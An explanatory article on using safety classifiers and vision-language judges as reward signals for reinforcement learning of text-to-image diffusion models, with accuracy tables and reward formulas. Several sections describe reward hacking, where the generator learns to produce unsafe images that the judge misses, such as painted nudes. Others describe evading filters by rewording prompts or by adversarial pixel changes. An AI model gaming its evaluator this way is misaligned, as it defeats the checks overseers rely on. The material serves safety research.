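# Safety classifiers and vision-language judges as rewards for reinforcement learning of diffusion models

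## Training an image generator against a safety score

A text-to-image generator produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. After the generator's main training, developers can make it safer with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The generator produces images, an automatic judge scores each one for safety, and a training algorithm changes the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring images more likely. This score is called the safety reward, and it is higher for images the judge rates safer. The judge may be a safety classifier, which is a model trained to detect unsafe images, or a vision-language judge, which takes both images and text as input and can answer questions about an image.

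Researchers first used reinforcement learning on diffusion models for purposes other than safety. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used it to make images easier to compress, more attractive, or closer to their prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) observes that this line of work has mostly focused on attractiveness and prompt matching, and that when developers addressed safety at all, they usually did so by cleaning their data or filtering prompts. Safety is a small part of a fast-growing field. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers since mid-2025 on a single family of these algorithms, covering images, video, speech and 3D models.

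### From noise to a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. During training, random noise corrupts each image to a varying degree, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in its input, a procedure called the sampler subtracts a little of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically dozens of times, until a clean image remains. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model takes many small steps because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard. The picture's coarse structure forms first and its fine detail later, a progression that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats as characteristic of diffusion models.

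Stable Diffusion, the open model behind many of the safety experiments, denoises a compressed version of an image called a latent. It follows a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, which has two networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that grid. The latent keeps the image's content but drops detail that people barely notice, so denoising it takes far less computation than denoising a full image. The decoder runs only once, after all the denoising steps, so a judge that expects an ordinary picture usually cannot score anything until the image is finished.

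A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that the denoising network draws on at every step. According to *BoxDiff* (2023), Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned images so that an image and a fitting caption get nearby vectors in a shared space.

The starting noise is random, so one prompt yields a different picture each time. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation. Among ten images for the same prompt, some will be safer than others, and the training algorithm can make images like those more likely.

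Newer generators such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX use flow matching instead. In *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), training blends the latent of a real image with noise in varying proportions, along a straight line from one to the other, and the network learns the velocity, meaning the direction and speed of movement along that line. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities to an image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the current dominance of flow matching to its good results with far fewer steps. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) places diffusion and flow matching in one family of models that carry noise to data along a continuous path. Diffusion samplers commonly add a little fresh noise at each step, but the standard flow sampler follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so training a flow model by reinforcement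 learning requires adding randomness to the sampler.

Published experiments tend to use older models. Stable Diffusion 1.4, still a common test subject in 2026, dates from 2022. FLUX.1 is two generations old, as Black Forest Labs (2026) reports placing FLUX 3 on the EU market on 16 July 2026.

### Where unsafe images come from, and what a filter can do about them

Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures, largely gathered from the web, which contains a great deal of pornography and violence. Schramowski and colleagues examine Stable Diffusion, whose training began with about 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a public web-scraped dataset. The compilers of LAION-5B had labeled the images they thought inappropriate but left them in so that users could decide for themselves, and the developers of Stable Diffusion chose not to remove them. The resulting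 model generates such images on request, and sometimes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. For example, Schramowski and colleagues found an association between words for Asian people and sexual imagery in the dataset, and found it again in the images the model generates from prompts with no sexual content.

Some developers filter their training data to make their generators safer. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), for example, mentions filtering for harmful and illegal content. But according to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a generator can produce an unlawful picture either by drawing on harmful features in the data or by combining lawful features into an unlawful composite. Filtering helps with the second case only to the extent that it removes the features being combined, and many of those are ordinary. It is also expensive at scale and can't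 fix a model that has already been trained.

The other common remedy is to put a filter around the finished model. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between filters that check the prompt and block generation, and filters that classify the finished image and withhold it. Neither kind changes the generator. Filtering can be enough on a hosted service, where customers see only the images the company returns, and Black Forest Labs expects ordinary moderation to catch most of its models' remaining failures. But attackers can evade filters by rewording a prompt so that it no longer resembles the forbidden vocabulary or, as Han and Lee describe, by altering the image so that a person still recognizes it as unsafe but the classifier's measurements no longer match what it was built to detect.

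Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its safety filter. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker that withholds images it classifies as not safe for work (NSFW), but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website producing images of the kind the checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction. Developers also cannot recall a model after release. These are the main reasons to change the weights, because the protection is then part of the model itself and the user cannot remove it by deleting a few lines of code. A retrained generator, including a hosted one, may also be able to answer a dubious prompt with an acceptable picture, where a filter could only refuse.

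A determined user can undo the change by fine-tuning the model again in the opposite direction. Black Forest Labs trains its models further before release to suppress certain concepts, but it concedes that its tests could not directly measure resistance to such fine-tuning. It hopes mainly to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker would need, and it keeps its filters as well.

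### The training loop

Training against a safety reward is a cycle of four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a prepared collection.
2. Generate images for them with the generator as it currently stands, keeping a record of the denoising steps that led to each image.
3. Give each finished image to the judge and note the reward.
4. Adjust the weights so that the denoising steps behind better-than-expected images become more likely, and those behind worse-than-expected images less likely.

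The cycle then repeats with the updated generator until the reward stops rising or something else goes wrong. Step 4 uses a policy gradient, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a popular variant, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the "expected" reward is the average reward of several images generated from the same prompt.

The reinforcement learning algorithm uses only the judge's score, regardless of how the judge produced it. The judge can therefore be a commercial moderation service, a classifier that outputs only yes or no, or a vision-language model whose written answer is converted into a score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) advocates a different approach for judges that are neural networks with accessible internals. It calculates how each small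 change to the image would alter the score and uses that information to update the generator directly. Reinforcement learning discards this information, which the paper considers a serious waste when it is available. Reinforcement learning also takes more computing time, because every image in every round requires a full run of denoising and usually receives a single score at the end, which gives little information about which steps made the picture safe or unsafe.

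Trainers often save a great deal of memory by updating only a small add-on to the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose output is added to that of the original layers. Users can later scale the add-on to strengthen or weaken its effect, or remove it entirely. This is convenient for research, but it is a drawback when the add-on is a safeguard in a publicly available model, because people who download the model can remove it.

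### Learning from current outputs and learning from fixed examples

Most earlier attempts to train image generators to be safer used a dataset prepared in advance. In supervised fine-tuning, each unsafe prompt is paired with a safe picture, which the generator learns to imitate. In preference training, each prompt comes with a safe picture and an unsafe one, and the generator learns to favor the safe one. Both methods require someone to find or make these pictures for every kind of harm the training should cover.

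The reward loop needs no target image. The judge only has to tell which of the generator's own images are safer, so nobody has to decide what the right picture for a violent prompt would look like. These images also come from the current version of the model. Kumar and colleagues make this their main argument against fixed examples, since a dataset that stays the same while the model changes gives no signal about unsafe images that emerge during training. If the model stops drawing one kind of nudity and starts drawing another, the judge will score the new kind in the next round.

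The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the judge is right about images no one has seen before. A person can remove bad pairs from a fixed dataset before training starts. In the reward loop, the judge's mistakes also shape what the generator learns, and the generator may learn to produce exactly the images the judge gets wrong.

The distinction between online training, which scores fresh outputs, and offline training, which learns from stored ones, is also not sharp. Some methods generate a batch of images, keep or emphasize the high scorers, fine-tune on those, and repeat, which Clark and colleagues call a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Researchers also use the terms differently. Kumar and colleagues list the method of Black and colleagues as offline, but Black and colleagues describe alternating between sampling from the current model and updating it, which is online in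 the ordinary sense.

### What the user has to supply

Training against a safety score requires no target images, but it does require a judge whose scores track what people would call unsafe. It also requires prompts that provoke some unsafe images, since otherwise the generator has no low-scoring examples to learn from. A safety score also doesn't measure whether the generator still does what it is otherwise for. A model that answered every prompt with an empty meadow would score perfectly. Clark and colleagues describe a milder form of this failure, in which the generator loses its variety and settles on a narrow type of high-scoring image. Such failures are called reward hacking, which they regard as a sign of a deficient reward.

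Trainers therefore combine the safety reward with scores for other qualities, or at least monitor those qualities during training. One such quality is text alignment, which is how well an image matches its prompt. It is commonly measured by CLIP score, the similarity between the image's and prompt's vectors in CLIP's shared space. CLIP score takes little compute and needs no reference image, but it matches human judgment poorly on prompts that specify numbers or positions of objects. With an unsafe prompt, it can also conflict with the safety reward, because the image that best matches the prompt may be unsafe.

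Aesthetic predictors estimate how highly people would rate an image's looks. The usual choice is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model on top of CLIP's image vectors. Black and colleagues used a version trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't match the prompt. Since CLIP underlies both of these scores and also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, one blind spot in CLIP can affect the generator, the reward and the measurement together.

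The best-known benchmark for testing a generator's safety after training is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues assembled. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for image generators and that tend to produce inappropriate images, such as nudity and violence. Many of the prompts look harmless, so I2P tests for unrequested unsafe images as well as requested ones. I2P contains only prompts, so the tester has to choose a detector to count the unsafe images, and it should be one that was not used in the reward.

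Two further measures test whether the generator has kept its general abilities. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) estimates the statistical distance between a large set of generated images and a set of real photographs or other reference images; lower is better. It ignores the prompts. GenEval, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), measures only whether an image contains what its prompt specified. Its 553 prompts follow simple templates, such as a photo of one named object to the left of another, and an object detector checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, place and color. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt.

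*EPIC* (2026) prefers GenEval 2 and treats the original GenEval as a secondary measure, on the grounds that strong generators have almost no room left to improve on it and its automatic checker now fails many images that do satisfy the prompt. The original can still show whether safety training has damaged older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which have plenty of room to improve, though a small change in the score may come as much from the checker as from the generator.

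## Choosing a safety classifier and turning its output into a reward

Researchers usually judge images with an existing safety classifier instead of building one. The choice of classifier determines what the generator learns to avoid, because the reward doesn't penalize harm that the classifier fails to recognize. Classifiers may output a list of body parts, a probability, or only a yes or no, but the training algorithm needs a single number for each image, so researchers also have to choose a formula that converts the output into a reward.

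### NudeNet: finding exposed body parts

notAI-tech's *NudeNet* is an open-source nudity detector. The current version uses YOLOv8, a fast object-detection network, to draw a box around each body part it recognizes and attach a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. There are 18 labels: nine for exposed parts, seven for covered parts, and two for male and female faces. The exposed parts include breasts, genitals and buttocks, but also feet, armpits and bellies. Older releases also had a classifier that gave the whole image a probability of being safe or unsafe. According to notAI-tech, the training data for an older detector was 160,000 images that software had labeled automatically, so the detector may have inherited some of that software's mistakes.

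A sample result in NudeNet's documentation lists a face and five exposed regions: a belly (confidence 0.85), two breasts (0.80 and 0.77), armpits (0.70) and female genitals (0.68). The user has to decide how to combine these detections into one result. Counting every exposed region gives five, counting only breasts and genitals gives three, and a yes-or-no rule labels the image unsafe. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would discard the genital detection but keep the armpit detection.

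Researchers use different NudeNet versions, classes and thresholds. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses NudeNet 2 with four body-part classes on one benchmark and NudeNet 3.4 with six classes on three others. It sets the threshold at 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev, in each case to match earlier papers. Reported counts also vary for the same unmodified model. Kumar and colleagues report 646 detections in the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces from the I2P prompts, using a threshold of 0.6. The counts in *Selective Amnesia* (2023) for the same model and prompts add up to 809. More than half of those, 424, are armpits, bellies and feet, which a person in summer clothes might show. A reward that counted every exposed region would therefore penalize pictures of people dressed for summer.

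NudeNet also makes errors. *Scissorhands* (2024) notes a significant rate of false positives on I2P images, and *Selective Amnesia* found by manual inspection that the detector often gets a person's gender wrong, which matters if the reward treats male and female chests differently. NudeNet only has labels for faces and body parts, so an image of a clothed corpse in a pool of blood would receive a perfect safety score.

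### Classifiers that score the whole image

Other classifiers return a probability for the whole image instead of detecting body parts. Falconsai's *nsfw image detection* has over six million downloads a month. It is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. Falconsai started with a model that Google had trained on a large general image collection, then trained it further on about 80,000 proprietary images labeled "normal" or "nsfw". The input is only 224 by 224 pixels, so small details may disappear.

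Falconsai reports 98.0% accuracy on its evaluation set. The evaluation's duration and speed imply that the set had about 16,000 images, a fifth of 80,000, so the test images probably came from the same collection as the training images. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on generated images, particularly when the generator is being trained with that classifier. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used it as the reward for training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to stop producing nudity.

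NSFW-Detection-DL returns two scores, "Neutral" for how safe an image is and "Sensitive" for how unsafe it is. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses both scores in the reward for removing nudity from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.

Stable Diffusion's own safety checker encodes the finished image with CLIP and compares it with the text vectors of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". If the image's similarity to any of them exceeds a preset threshold, the checker withholds the image. Schramowski and colleagues decided against using the checker to measure safety in their work on Safe Latent Diffusion because it flagged too many harmless images, though they thought it suitable for warning users. Another drawback of using it as a reward is that it normally outputs only a yes or no.

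Commercial moderation services often distinguish more kinds of content. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, for example, has broad classes for explicit and suggestive images, plus narrower ones for sexual activity, sex toys, and male and female nudity. Google's service covers violence and medical images as well as sexual content. A trainer can use these classes to express a fairly detailed content policy, but has to send every training image to an outside company and cannot inspect or freeze the model that scores it.

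### Q16: a broader notion of inappropriate

Q16 covers more than sex and nudity. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) developed it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* to help people document image datasets. It is named after a question in a standard documentation form that asks whether a dataset contains anything offensive, insulting, threatening or otherwise upsetting.

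Q16 classifies images using CLIP and two learned vectors, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones. It computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the image's CLIP vector and each learned vector, then uses a softmax function to convert the two similarities into probabilities. The learned vectors start as CLIP's encodings of sentences saying that the image is about something negative or something positive. Training adjusts these vectors directly and leaves CLIP unchanged. The resulting vectors, called soft prompts, no longer correspond to any particular wording.

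Q16's training examples come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), 2,941 images that 2,716 people in the United States rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). The 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 are labeled inappropriate, and the 712 with a mean above 3.5 serve as counterexamples. The best version classified 96.3% of these images correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. About 60 training images were enough to exceed 90% accuracy, which suggests that CLIP had already learned most of the distinction from its captioned pictures.

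The high accuracy applies only to clear cases, since the 1,267 images with middling ratings were in neither group. Borderline images are common in safety training, because a generator that is learning to avoid violence will produce many partly violent images. When Schramowski and colleagues ran a stricter version, with 1.5 as the limit for negative examples, on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, it flagged 40,501. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. This was tolerable for the original purpose, in which a person reviews the flagged images, and the developers advised against removing images based on the classifier's output alone. A reward loop uses that output without any human review.

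Q16 is also weak on nudity, because SMID contains little or none of it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues therefore paired Q16 with NudeNet and called an image inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or NudeNet detected exposed genitals. Many later papers copied this pairing. Because of its false positives, the pair can't reliably measure very low rates of inappropriate images. It still flagged 9% of images made with the strongest version of the Safe Latent Diffusion method, and Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the pair's false positive rate was about the same.

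### Measured accuracy

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on the same set of 5,060 images from the web and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labeled the images using the 11 categories of unsafe content in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so part of each classifier's error reflects real disagreement about what is unsafe.

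The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 1. The table includes GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, for comparison.

| Classifier | Category | Web images | Generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
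| LAION's NSFW detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet (whole-image version) | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4V | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Q16 | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.784 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.533 |
| Q16 | Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.483 |

NudeNet scored low partly because the sexual category is broader than nudity and includes suggestive poses and sex toys. The score also comes from the older whole-image classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the current body-part detector works. Q16 and NudeNet together scored 0.665 on the categories the two cover.

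All three conventional classifiers for sexual content did worse on generated images, although the columns are not strictly comparable because F1 also depends on how many unsafe images a test set contains. Qu and colleagues examined the errors and found that the classifiers tended to miss nudity in an artistic style and often misclassified grids of several small pictures, a common layout among generated images. To check this, they took real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had detected, used Stable Diffusion to repaint them in the style of an oil painting, and separately rearranged them into grids. Detection generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The experiment was small, with 17 originals and 153 variants after screening, but the result is consistent with how the classifiers were trained, since NudeNet, Q16 and LAION's detector all used real-world images. A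 classifier trained only on generated images did better on generated sexual images (0.815) than on sexual images from the web (0.692).

This weakness is a particular problem for safety training because the standard prompts tend to produce the sort of nudity that these classifiers are worst at detecting. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) observes that the nudes Stable Diffusion produces from the paper's sample I2P prompts consistently look classical or painterly, because the prompts evoke nudity through style and seldom name it.

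Qu and colleagues also tested the classifiers against tiny changes to an image's pixels. Random noise had almost no effect on the conventional classifiers. But when an algorithm chose the changes using information from inside the classifier, the strongest attack caused errors on nearly every image that had been classified correctly. Reinforcement learning has no direct way to find such changes, whereas the method of Clark and colleagues uses the same kind of information from inside the judge as these attacks.

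Trainers who want better accuracy on generated images can train a classifier on such images. Qu and colleagues added small networks to CLIP and trained them on 80% of their dataset. The classifier scored 0.859 on the remainder, but only 0.752 on average across five other datasets and 0.365 on SMID, the images that Q16 learned from. Even GPT-4V scored only 0.532 on SMID. SMID's standard, "morally negative", evidently differs from that of Qu and colleagues' dataset, "against OpenAI's content policy", so a generator trained on one will not necessarily satisfy the other.

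For nudity alone, a whole-image classifier such as Falconsai's is the easiest choice because it is free, quick and returns a probability. NudeNet suits a trainer who needs a precise rule, such as allowing bare chests but not genitals. Q16 is useful for violence and gore, and its output can serve as a reward for training a separate model that rewrites prompts, but it must be paired with another classifier to cover sexual content. Speed matters because a training run may score tens of thousands of images. Falconsai's evaluation log shows about 52 images a second, or 1,000 in 19 seconds. In 2024, GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost $20 to score the same number, though such models have since become much cheaper.

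### From a score to a reward

Suppose a classifier gives three images unsafe probabilities of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.97. With p for the unsafe probability, three common conversions give these rewards:

| Unsafe probability p | 1 − p | 1 if p is below 0.5, else 0 | Log-odds, ln((1 − p)/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 | 3.89 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | −3.48 |

The threshold discards the most information. It treats the borderline image like the clearly safe one, and an improvement from 0.97 to 0.55 would not change the reward. In GRPO, if all the images for a prompt fall on one side of the threshold, their rewards are identical and the generator learns nothing from them. This is likely early in training on explicit prompts, when every image is unsafe, and again near the end, when every image is safe. A yes-or-no judge can provide only this kind of reward. One advantage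 of a threshold is that making an acceptable image even blander does not increase its reward.

Vysotskyi and colleagues used 1 − p. This reward ranks all three images correctly, and it is easy to combine with other rewards because it stays between 0 and 1. But the classifier computes p by squeezing an unbounded raw score into that range, so near either end even a large change in the raw score barely changes the reward. A small change in the raw score changes the reward by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.24 at p = 0.40 but only 0.029 at 0.97 and 0.020 at 0.02. The signal is therefore about eight times weaker for the worst image, which most needs to change, than for the borderline one.

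Using the log-odds as the reward undoes the squeezing, so equal changes in the raw score produce equal changes in reward. For a two-class model, the log-odds are the difference between the two raw outputs, which Falconsai's sample code exposes. But the reward then has no upper limit. Lowering p from 0.02 to 0.0002, a difference no viewer would notice, raises the reward by 4.6 points, as much as lowering it from 0.97 to 0.24. A trainer who uses log-odds should cap them, for example at 3 and −3. The reward is then flat again beyond the caps, but the trainer chooses where the flat region begins.

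How much the flattening matters also depends on the algorithm. GRPO typically divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Four images with p of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.999 have rewards between 0.03 and 0.001 under 1 − p, but after this step they range from about +1.4 to −1.3. This restores the safety signal but also amplifies any noise in the third decimal place of the classifier's output. If the trainer adds another reward with larger differences before this division, such as one for text alignment, that reward will dominate and the safety signal will remain weak. *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) is one paper that combines a nudity reward with one based on CLIP.

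If a classifier has several classes, the reward can be a weighted sum of their scores. *FlowErase-RL* gives the Neutral score a positive weight and the Sensitive score a negative one. If the two scores always add up to 1, this is only 1 − p on a different scale, and GRPO's normalization removes the scale when there is no other reward. With more classes, the weights determine which kinds of content count as unsafe. GantMan, a developer on GitHub, publishes a five-class classifier with a sample result of 0.44 for "porn", 0.52 for "sexy", and very little for the rest. The reward for this result is about 0.54 if only the pornographic classes count as unsafe, but 0.02 if "sexy" counts too.

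NudeNet outputs a list of detections, so it needs its own formula for turning them into a reward. One option is to subtract the highest confidence among the forbidden classes from 1, which gives 0.20 for the sample result above if breasts and genitals are forbidden. Another is to subtract a fixed amount for each forbidden region, which rewards partial progress but also favors pictures with fewer people. Detectors usually discard boxes below some minimum confidence, so either reward stops changing once the list is empty.

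To combine two classifiers, the trainer can average their rewards or use the lower one. Suppose an image has an unsafe probability of 0.02 for nudity and 0.97 for violence. The average reward is about 0.5, so the absence of nudity partly makes up for the violence. The lower reward is 0.03, which corresponds to the either-classifier rule of Schramowski and colleagues. Using the lower reward is stricter, but it combines both classifiers' false positives. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, independently of the other, the pair flags nearly 10%. It also requires the two probabilities to be comparable. If one classifier routinely gives harmless images 0.3 and the other gives them 0.01, the first will determine most of the rewards.

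### What the classifier's mistakes teach the generator

A filter that wrongly blocks a harmless image affects only that image, but a wrong reward changes the generator's weights and can affect every later image with similar features.

The effect of a classifier's mistake depends on how the images for a prompt differ. Suppose the prompt asks for a spider on a leaf and the judge is Q16, which tends to flag spiders. If the spider is equally clear in every image, the rewards are all equally low, and the mistake gives GRPO no training signal. But if the spider is small, blurred or missing in one image, that image gets the highest reward, and the generator starts learning to draw spiders badly.

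Clark and colleagues saw a change of this kind when they fine-tuned a generator with an NSFW classifier. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits. Afterward it produced swimsuits lying flat, without people. They used direct gradients, but reinforcement learning could lead to the same change because the preference came from the classifier. They present the result as a success, since the prompt is ambiguous and a garment by itself is safer for work, but it might be a failure for users who need pictures of people in swimsuits. Similarly, a NudeNet reward that penalized visible armpits and bellies would favor long sleeves or pictures without people.

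The F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. When Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on hateful content, Q16 wrongly flagged 17% of the safe images and missed 31% of the unsafe ones, whereas GPT-4V wrongly flagged 43% and missed 14%. As a reward, GPT-4V would penalize more harmless images, and Q16 would leave more hateful ones unpenalized. Both missed some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols, which a reward combining the two would also miss.

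Training can also push the generator toward unsafe images that the classifier misses. If the classifier assigns an unsafe probability of 0.97 to a photographic nude and 0.40 to an equally explicit oil painting, the painting earns the higher reward, and training may shift the generator from photographs to paintings without making its output less explicit. The average reward would still rise, and a second detector also trained on photographs might well show the same apparent improvement.

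## Using a vision-language model as the safety judge

A classifier that misses nudes in oil paintings will keep missing them until someone collects labeled paintings and retrains it. With a vision-language model, the trainer can first try writing in the instructions that painted nudity counts. The model receives the instructions together with the image, so changing the policy requires new text but no new dataset. The trainer can also write exceptions for which no standard classifier has a class, such as allowing wounds in first-aid illustrations.

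A vision-language model can also take the generator's prompt as input. This matters when an image is offensive only in combination with its prompt. An ordinary portrait is fine for the prompt "a bus driver" but may be offensive for "a typical criminal". NudeNet and Q16 receive only the image, so they would give it the same score in both cases.

Most vision-language models use an image encoder to turn the image into vectors. A small network called a projector transforms these vectors, which then enter a language model along with the text instructions. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. A trainer can take the reward from the finished answer, from these probabilities, or from the internal vectors that produce them.

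### Written verdicts and ratings

LlavaGuard and ImageGuard are vision-language models fine-tuned to judge whether images are safe. According to *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both follow the prompt design of Llama Guard, an earlier moderation model for text, and spell out the rules in the prompt. LlavaGuard writes a safety rating, a category of harm and a rationale. ImageGuard has extra attention layers that feed information about the image into the text at several depths of the language model. When a LlavaGuard rating looks wrong, a person can read the rationale to see which rule the model cited, but the rationale may not reflect how the model arrived at the rating.

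The simplest reward, 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", produces ties, as a classifier with a threshold does. Longer rating scales don't reliably help. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for automatic judges of generated images, tried several scales with 15 vision-language models on pairs of images in which one matched the prompt better. On average, the models gave the better match a higher rating in 38% of pairs on a scale of 0 to 10 and in 32% on a scale of 0 to 100, with ties counted as errors.

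### The probability of "yes"

Suppose the trainer asks whether each of two images complies with the policy, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.62 for the first and 0.91 for the second. The written answer would be "yes" both times, but the probabilities distinguish the two images. Reading them is also fast, because the model doesn't have to generate a written answer.

The model may assign some probability to other openings, such as the start of an explanation, so comparing "yes" only with "no" is safer. The difference between the model's raw outputs for the two words gives the log-odds, as with a two-class classifier. The same idea works for ratings. If the model gives "good" (4 points) a probability of 0.5, "average" (3 points) 0.3 and "poor" (2 points) 0.2, the expected rating is 3.3, which falls between the ratings that a written answer could give.

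The trainer needs access to the probabilities, which open-weight models always provide but hosted models may not. It is also unclear how much small differences in the scores mean. Zhou and colleagues argue that such models learn from a few discrete answers, which biases the scores and gives the models little training in distinguishing images of nearly equal quality.

### A trained reward head

Zhou and colleagues built LLaVA-Reward to output a continuous score directly instead of text. They took an existing vision-language model and replaced the layer that predicts words with a reward head, a small network that outputs a single number. The main version uses Phi-3.5-vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, and a larger one uses Qwen2.5-VL, with about 8 billion.

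The head compensates for two weaknesses of these language models. Each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions, and the image comes before the text, so the text cannot influence how the model represents the image. Information about the image also fades in the deeper layers. The head therefore uses cross-attention, in which one vector, the query, selects relevant information from a set of other vectors. Here the query is the language model's final vector at the end of the text, and the others are the image vectors as they leave the projector, before any fading. A linear layer turns the result into the score.

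Training updates only the projector, the reward head and a LoRA adapter, while the image encoder and the language model's original weights stay frozen. Each criterion, such as safety or text alignment, has its own adapter, so one copy of the large model can provide several rewards.

The loss depends on the training data. For pairs of images made from the same prompt, LLaVA-Reward can use a ranking loss:

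−ln σ((s₁ − s₂)/T)

Here s₁ is the score of the preferred image and s₂ the score of the rejected one. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant T sets how large a lead counts as decisive. With T = 1, the loss is 0.13 when the preferred image leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. The scores can therefore rank the images in a GRPO group, but no fixed score separates safe images from unsafe ones.

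For single labeled images, the loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln σ(s) for a safe image and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for an unsafe one. This makes σ(s) an estimate of the probability that the image is safe, which gives the scale a fixed zero point. Zhou and colleagues trained the safety adapter with this loss on about 8,100 labeled images from UnsafeBench, so its score is the log-odds of a two-class classifier. As with other classifiers, the main limitation is that LLaVA-Reward takes no policy text, so a trainer who wants a different policy needs different labels.

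### Telling similar images apart

Chen and colleagues built the safety part of MJ-Bench from pairs of similar images, one safe and one unsafe. For some pairs, they took prompts from I2P, used GPT-3.5 to remove the one or two most toxic words, and generated one image from each version. For others, they collected NSFW images and covered the offending areas by inpainting, which redraws part of a picture. The judge should score the safe image higher.

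The table's "with ties" column counts ties as errors, and its "without ties" column excludes tied pairs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of pairs in which the judge picked a winner. HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward are models trained to predict which images people prefer. The figures for LlavaGuard, ImageGuard and LLaVA-Reward come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from Chen and colleagues.

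| Judge | Accuracy with ties (%) | Accuracy without ties (%) | Pairs decided (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Reward (Qwen) | 59.2 | 93.6 | 63 |
| LLaVA-Reward (Phi) | 55.2 | 92.1 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 100.0 | 35 |
| LlavaGuard | 5.6 | 90.9 | 6 |
| ImageGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ImageReward | 24.9 | 38.7 | 64 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 46 |
| CLIPScore | 12.7 | 33.3 | 38 |

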